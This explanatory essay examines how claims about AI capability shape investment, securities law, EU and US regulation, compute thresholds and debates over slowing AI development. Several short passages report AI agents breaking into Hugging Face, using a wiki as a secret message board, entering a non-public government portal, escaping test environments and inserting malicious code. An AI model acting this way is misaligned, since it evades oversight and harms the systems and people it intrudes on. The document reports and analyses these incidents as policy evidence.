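If a data centre costs $100 billion and would return $1 trillion if the AI succeeds, the investment breaks even at a 10% chance of success, assuming the centre would be worthless otherwise. If it would still be worth $70 billion after a failure, the break-even chance falls to about 3%. But this remaining value is likely to be low when the company needs it most. If AI falls short of expectations across the industry, many companies will have spare computers at the same time, and their chips will soon be out of date.

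Companies also point to demand that already exists. In January 2026 Microsoft reported that customers had signed contracts for about $625 billion of future services. About 45% of this came from OpenAI, whose ability to pay depends on its own future sales. Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic and also sell it computing. When Anthropic signs a contract because it forecasts more capable models, its supplier can present the contract as evidence of demand. An investor who treats the forecast and the contract as separate evidence counts the forecast twice.

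### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a claim that OpenAI had reached AGI could have changed how much money it owed Microsoft. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, its licence covered only technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI and Microsoft a financial reason to dispute it.

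The companies needed a definition of AGI to apply such a clause. The Information reported in 2024 that they had agreed to define it as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for OpenAI's earliest investors. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a poor measure of capability. A system that only chose advertisements might earn that much, and one that could do any human job might earn little if competitors offered the same thing cheaply.

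In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure for declaring AGI. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the new terms in his history of the clause. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified the declaration or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. The companies said in February 2026 that the definition and the procedure had not changed.

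Two months later the companies gave up the arrangement, having found it easier to do business without deciding whether AGI existed. OpenAI announced an amended agreement on 27 April 2026, promising both companies more certainty, and Willison considers the AGI clause to have ended on that date. When Brockman said in September that he thought AGI had arrived, his statement therefore triggered no panel review and no change in Microsoft's rights.

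### Present abilities and forecasts in US law

Under US law, a company needs evidence before it advertises what its product can do now. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied this rule to DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay settled, and the final order of February 2025 required it to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming that its service performed like a real lawyer unless it had evidence. The FTC needed to show only that DoNotPay had no good grounds for saying its own product could do a lawyer's work, not that no AI system could.

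Fraud law covers what founders tell investors. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities and wire fraud. He had raised more than $40 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases without human help. Prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines were making the purchases by hand. AI agents can now make many such purchases, but that is no defence, because the charges concern what he said the app could do at the time.

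The law gives forecasts more latitude, because a person can honestly predict something that doesn't happen. The "safe harbor" in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 generally protects a company in lawsuits by private investors if the company identified its statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors have to prove that the company knew the forecast was false.

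Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbor. Buyers in these offerings have less of a public record to check the company's statements against. Under the Securities Act of 1933, they can sue over an important false statement in the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

Forecasts in a first offering still have some protection. Courts may dismiss a legal claim over a forecast if specific warnings accompanied it, and a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule protects forecasts that a company makes in good faith and on a reasonable basis. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. Such an opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion.

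Anthropic's statement that its next models may soon meet its threshold is a forecast. Its statement that no existing model has done so is a judgement about the present, so under *Omnicare* it matters whether the company sincerely believed this and whether it made its grounds look stronger than they were by leaving out facts.

These rules give companies a strong reason to include warnings, and Anthropic devoted 93 of its 335 pages to them, according to Ortutay. But a warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet on this ground, over a security flaw in its Google+ social network. In its November amendment, Anthropic warned that research might speed up without its noticing and disclosed that this had already happened.

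The SEC declared Anthropic's registration effective on 18 November, which allowed the sale to go ahead, but it did not check the company's claims about its models. The company had to tell buyers on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that no regulator had approved the shares or passed judgement on the accuracy of the prospectus.

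## Capability claims in law and policy

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, used a forecast about AI to argue for a more flexible EU budget (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). She said that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would not approach human reasoning until around 2050. She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

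The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) made a freedom of information request to find out what this was based on. The Commission eventually produced statements by three executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI (Combs, 2025, *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*).

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter from 73 scientists in Europe and North America (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A week later more than 200 people had signed it. The signatories called the forecast "unscientific and inaccurate" (quoted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025) and described the executives' remarks as marketing. They asked von der Leyen to retract the statement and seek impartial scientific evidence.

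The Commission replied that it was only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, not predicting human-level AI for the following year (RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). This claim is much weaker and easier to support than the one in the speech.

### Was the forecast justified, and did it come true?

The criticism that von der Leyen's grounds were unscientific was largely fair. The three executives were well informed, but they all gained from high expectations of AI. Their public forecasts were also less definite than hers. Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Huang guessed in March 2024 that AI would do well on every human test within five years.

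The Commission could have found better evidence. By May 2025 METR had published its first time-horizon chart, which showed rapid progress on software tasks. It would have supported the claim that older forecasts were too slow, though it couldn't show that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, the signatories said that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. They were right that nobody had enough data to establish the prediction, but some evidence supported it.

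Calling the forecast "inaccurate" also required evidence, because a forecast made on weak grounds can still turn out to be true. To know in November 2025 that this forecast was wrong, the signatories would have had to know what AI would be unable to do in 2026.

In 2026 AI systems disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture and found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median human tester on nearly every level. AI matched or exceeded human ability in reasoning of this kind, but remained weaker where success depends on judgement. Von der Leyen never defined "human reasoning", but her forecast came true on most ordinary readings of the term.

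Executives' statements are still not a good basis for policy. In July 2020 Elon Musk told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years, which turned out to be wrong. A government that believed every such forecast would sometimes be right, but it wouldn't know which forecasts were correct.

Her argument for flexibility hardly depended on the forecast. She pointed out that 90% of the EU budget is allocated from the start, and that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. That uncertainty is a good reason to keep money in reserve whether AI matches human reasoning in 2026 or 2050.

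Other decisions depend more on the forecast being right. A reserve fund can go to flood relief if AI advances less than expected, but a data centre is much harder to repurpose. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, object to the expectation, also found in the Commission's AI Continent plan, that the next models will bring a leap towards AGI. They connect this expectation with the EU's aim of tripling its data centre capacity within five to seven years.

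### Computing power as a stand-in for capability

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most capable models need a test that companies and officials can apply. The EU and California both start with the amount of computation used in training, measured by the number of individual arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer must test it, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

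For the main stage of a language model's training, the number of operations is roughly

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of adjustable settings in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A model with 100 billion settings and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold. With 400 billion settings and the same text, it needs 3.6 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. Both laws also count later training, such as reinforcement learning.

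A developer can estimate this number before training starts, when there is no model to test. The thresholds are also hard to reach cheaply or by accident. With 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations would take about 29 days. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that computing power is therefore a good first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, but shouldn't by itself determine what precautions a developer takes.

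Computing power is related to ability because, for a given method, more training reliably reduces a model's prediction error. But methods improve, and in 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations could be matched with 10^25 a little over two years later. A fixed threshold would then exclude models as capable as those it once covered.

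The amount of computation used in training also doesn't reflect changes made after training. A different harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with the same training computation. The amount also doesn't show what a model learned. A model trained on biological sequences could be dangerous in one field with far less computation than a large language model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI allowed for this by setting a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

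The two laws differ in how they treat other evidence. In the EU, a model over the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it exceptionally does not because of its particular characteristics. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many businesses have access to it. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to such a model, and the Commission can change the threshold as technology improves.

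California's definition of a frontier model depends on a threshold that applies even if a developer shows that its model is weak, and officials can't extend the definition to a capable model below it. From 2027, a state department will recommend updates to the definition every year, but only the legislature can make them. Evidence about ability matters at a later stage, when developers with frontier models and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic endorsed the law, noting that this requirement would formalise what it and several other companies already did. It also approved of the exemptions for smaller companies, which it considered less likely to develop powerful models.

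In California, computing power and revenue determine which companies have to look for dangerous abilities, and those companies set their own thresholds for them. A company with modest revenue and an unusually efficient training method could build a dangerous model without having to publish a framework for assessing such abilities.

### Who has to provide the evidence?

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047. He objected that it wasn't informed by an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. Some opponents of AI regulation want stronger evidence than such an analysis, and think governments should wait until someone has demonstrated a harm or a dangerous ability.

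Lawmakers have good reasons to ask for evidence before they make a rule. A rule based on an imagined danger can burden many harmless products and still miss the real danger. Once a rule exists, companies and officials build their work around it, which makes it hard to repeal. Governments also act on evidence that doesn't support their conclusions. Stanford HAI warns that decisions about regulation and funding already rest on questionable readings of benchmark results.

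In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should draw on scientific understanding and also help produce more evidence. They recommend encouraging developers to test models before release, requiring more disclosure about safety practices, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also ask policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. A model's ability to give instructions that anyone can find in a library is therefore weak evidence of added danger.

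Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because companies choose what to disclose about their own systems, harms that are easy to count get more attention than those that are hard to measure, and unprecedented dangers have no past cases to serve as evidence. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies also called for more evidence to delay regulation.

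The incidents of 2026 support the argument about disclosure. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that after a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI admitted that its agents had also used a German wiki as a secret message board and entered a non-public Australian government portal. Anyone who judged the danger only by the first reports would have underestimated it.

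The tobacco comparison is weaker. It shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but most people who ask for evidence aren't trying to protect an industry, and some alleged dangers turn out not to be real. Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable. They propose starting with rules that produce it, and list 15 goals for such rules, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and paying for independent assessments.

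The two papers therefore agree that a government doesn't need proof that a model is dangerous before requiring its developer to test it, just as a food inspector doesn't need proof of contamination before visiting a kitchen. The harder disagreement is about what to do when the tests are inconclusive and the developer wants to release the model.

Suppose p is the probability that the model is dangerous, H is the harm that releasing a dangerous model would cause, and B is the benefit people would lose if the government blocked a harmless one. Blocking the model has the lower expected cost when

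p > B / (B + H).

If blocking would cost $100 million in lost benefits and the possible harm is $1 billion, the government should block when the probability of harm is above about 9%. If the lost benefits are $10 billion and the possible harm is unchanged, the probability has to exceed about 91%. Waiting for proof is therefore sensible when the lost benefits would be much larger than the possible harm, and reckless when they would be much smaller.

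The formula doesn't specify how to estimate p and H. Someone who wants to block a model can therefore lower the required probability as far as they like by imagining a worse disaster. Evidence about the model's abilities limits both p and H. A model that fails at every step of a cyberattack under strong elicitation is less likely to cause a disaster, however bad that disaster would be.

### Anthropic's draft bill

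In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model's release if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one.

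The figures of 50 people and $1 billion also appear in California's SB 53, which uses them to define the disasters that developers have to plan for. Anthropic's draft uses them to help define when the government may intervene, so evidence that would be enough to require a plan might not be enough to stop a release.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the court's test for blocking a model would be demanding. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models, but the court would decide every question without deferring to them or to the Commerce Department. It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The government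 would presumably raise that harm in its own case, though.

"Imminent" may be the hardest condition to meet. Suppose testers show that a model can guide someone with basic training through every step of making a biological weapon. This would demonstrate the ability, but the weapon might still take months to make, and perhaps nobody would be trying yet. A court could reasonably find that the danger was real but not imminent. By the time anyone knew that someone was using the model this way, it might be too late to block the model, especially if people had already downloaded copies.

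A developer could also benefit from not knowing whether its model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes take precautions because they can't rule out such an ability. Under the draft, the Commerce Department couldn't get a court order on those grounds. It would have to show that the risk existed, so the model would stay available when the evidence was inconclusive.

Making the government prove its case has some merit, because officials can exaggerate a danger to punish a company they dislike. A claim that a model could cause a catastrophe deserves as much scrutiny as a claim that it could cure a disease. Hashim himself thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience with "a capricious executive branch". But courts can guard against abuse without requiring the government to show that a catastrophe is imminent, for example by quickly reviewing a temporary order.

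Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both that bill and Anthropic's draft require independent evaluation and would override many state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic's draft sets no standards for evaluators, lets them certify themselves, and never allows the Commerce Department to set standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. If so, the evidence reaching a court would be weaker than the court needed. Hashim still thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including its provisions on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research.

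Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft puts the company's existing proposals into legal language but leaves out some of what it would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his statement and accepts that a company may ask for less than its ideal law, but finds this compromise unacceptable. Cimino also promised to revise the wording on state laws, which he called "not precise enough", but that change wouldn't alter the test for blocking a model.

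### Claims of inability as arguments against rules

People who oppose a rule often say that AI can't do what the rule is meant to prevent. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that debate about existential risk was very premature until someone had a design for a system that could rival even a cat's ability to learn. O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* that some human qualities would be hard to replicate and that policy should focus on existing AI.

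LeCun's claim includes a useful standard of comparison, which many such claims lack. Cats learn to move around an unfamiliar house from very little experience, and the language models of 2023 couldn't. But a system can be dangerous without a cat's abilities. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 needed different ones, to find and exploit weaknesses in software. So even if LeCun was right about learning, it didn't follow that regulation could wait.

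O'Shaughnessy's claim is harder to test because O'Shaughnessy doesn't specify which qualities would be hard to replicate, or for how long. Concentrating on present-day AI was still reasonable in 2023, because existing systems were doing harm and officials could study them. Neither reason depends on a limit to what later systems can do.

Like any capability claim, a claim that AI can't do something should specify when it applies. A model's failure at a task today can show that the model doesn't need a restriction now, but it gives much less reason to postpone a law that will take years to come into force.

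The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply a little over four years later, in August 2025. At the average rate METR measured from 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of leading models would have doubled about eight times in that period, an increase by a factor of roughly 250. A legislator who assumed in 2021 that AI would not become much more capable would have written rules for systems that hardly anyone still used when the rules took effect.

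The same history also supports caution about regulating early. The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, the systems that people now worry about most. Lawmakers added those rules during the negotiations, so the Act would have lacked them if it had passed quickly in its first form. The argument for waiting because nobody yet knows what to regulate is therefore better than one that relies on AI remaining weak.

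### The time-horizon chart and the case for slowing down

The prospect of deliberately slowing AI development became front-page news in the United States in the summer of 2026. Nguyen and Fithian think METR's chart had already helped start advocacy for a slowdown, and they name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders among the advocates. They mention that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared the chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide that helped draw attention to climate change.

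It is hard to tell how much the chart influenced any one person. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse* quotes Sanders's February warning to the Senate about superintelligent AI, in which he cited "some very knowledgeable people". This appeal to expert opinion would be stronger if he had given the experts' reasons.

The comparison with the Keeling Curve is mainly useful for drawing attention to a trend. Instruments measure carbon dioxide directly, and physicists can explain why more of it warms the planet. METR's time horizon is a statistical estimate based on a chosen set of software tasks, and no similar theory connects a longer horizon with a particular amount of harm. An agent with a 40-hour horizon could be used to break into a bank's software or to repair it.

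The chart supports a slowdown only if the growing ability is dangerous, safety measures aren't keeping up, and slowing down would help. People who accept the same trend can reject any of these premises. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, reports that President Trump announced in September that US documents would call AI "super intelligence", while promising to encourage the technology rather than rein it in. He used a very strong term for what AI can do, but drew the opposite conclusion from those who want a slowdown. The new name also isn't evidence of ability, because renaming the software didn't change it.

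In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, took a middle position by signing a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if this ever became necessary. Building these tools would cost money, but the request needs less evidence than a slowdown does, because one can prepare for a slowdown without believing that it will soon be needed.

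The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI later called for slower development. LawAI notes that these calls followed incidents in which unreleased models escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Such demonstrated performance is much better evidence of danger than a chart of software tasks, because the systems did some of the things people feared. But it doesn't show how often such incidents would happen under better safeguards.

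Von der Leyen joined the calls in her annual address to the European Parliament on 16 September 2026. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that she wanted to pace the development of the most advanced models and promised closer cooperation on safety with countries such as Canada and the UK. She again cited the heads of AI companies, who she said were telling the Commission that it was time to slow down on self-improving models.

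*What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute, who disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric copied "almost wholesale". Von der Leyen nevertheless had better grounds than in 2025. She also cited recent incidents in which agents had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code, and outsiders can investigate an incident in a way they can't investigate an executive's expectations. The executives' advice was also less obviously self-serving, since a slowdown could cost them sales, though it might protect the leading companies from competitors.

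Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed her directness but thought the EU still lacked independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. He also wanted to know what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system would remain under meaningful human control. Such a system would stay available under Anthropic's draft bill, but it would be kept off the market if Europe required developers to show that they could control a system before releasing it.
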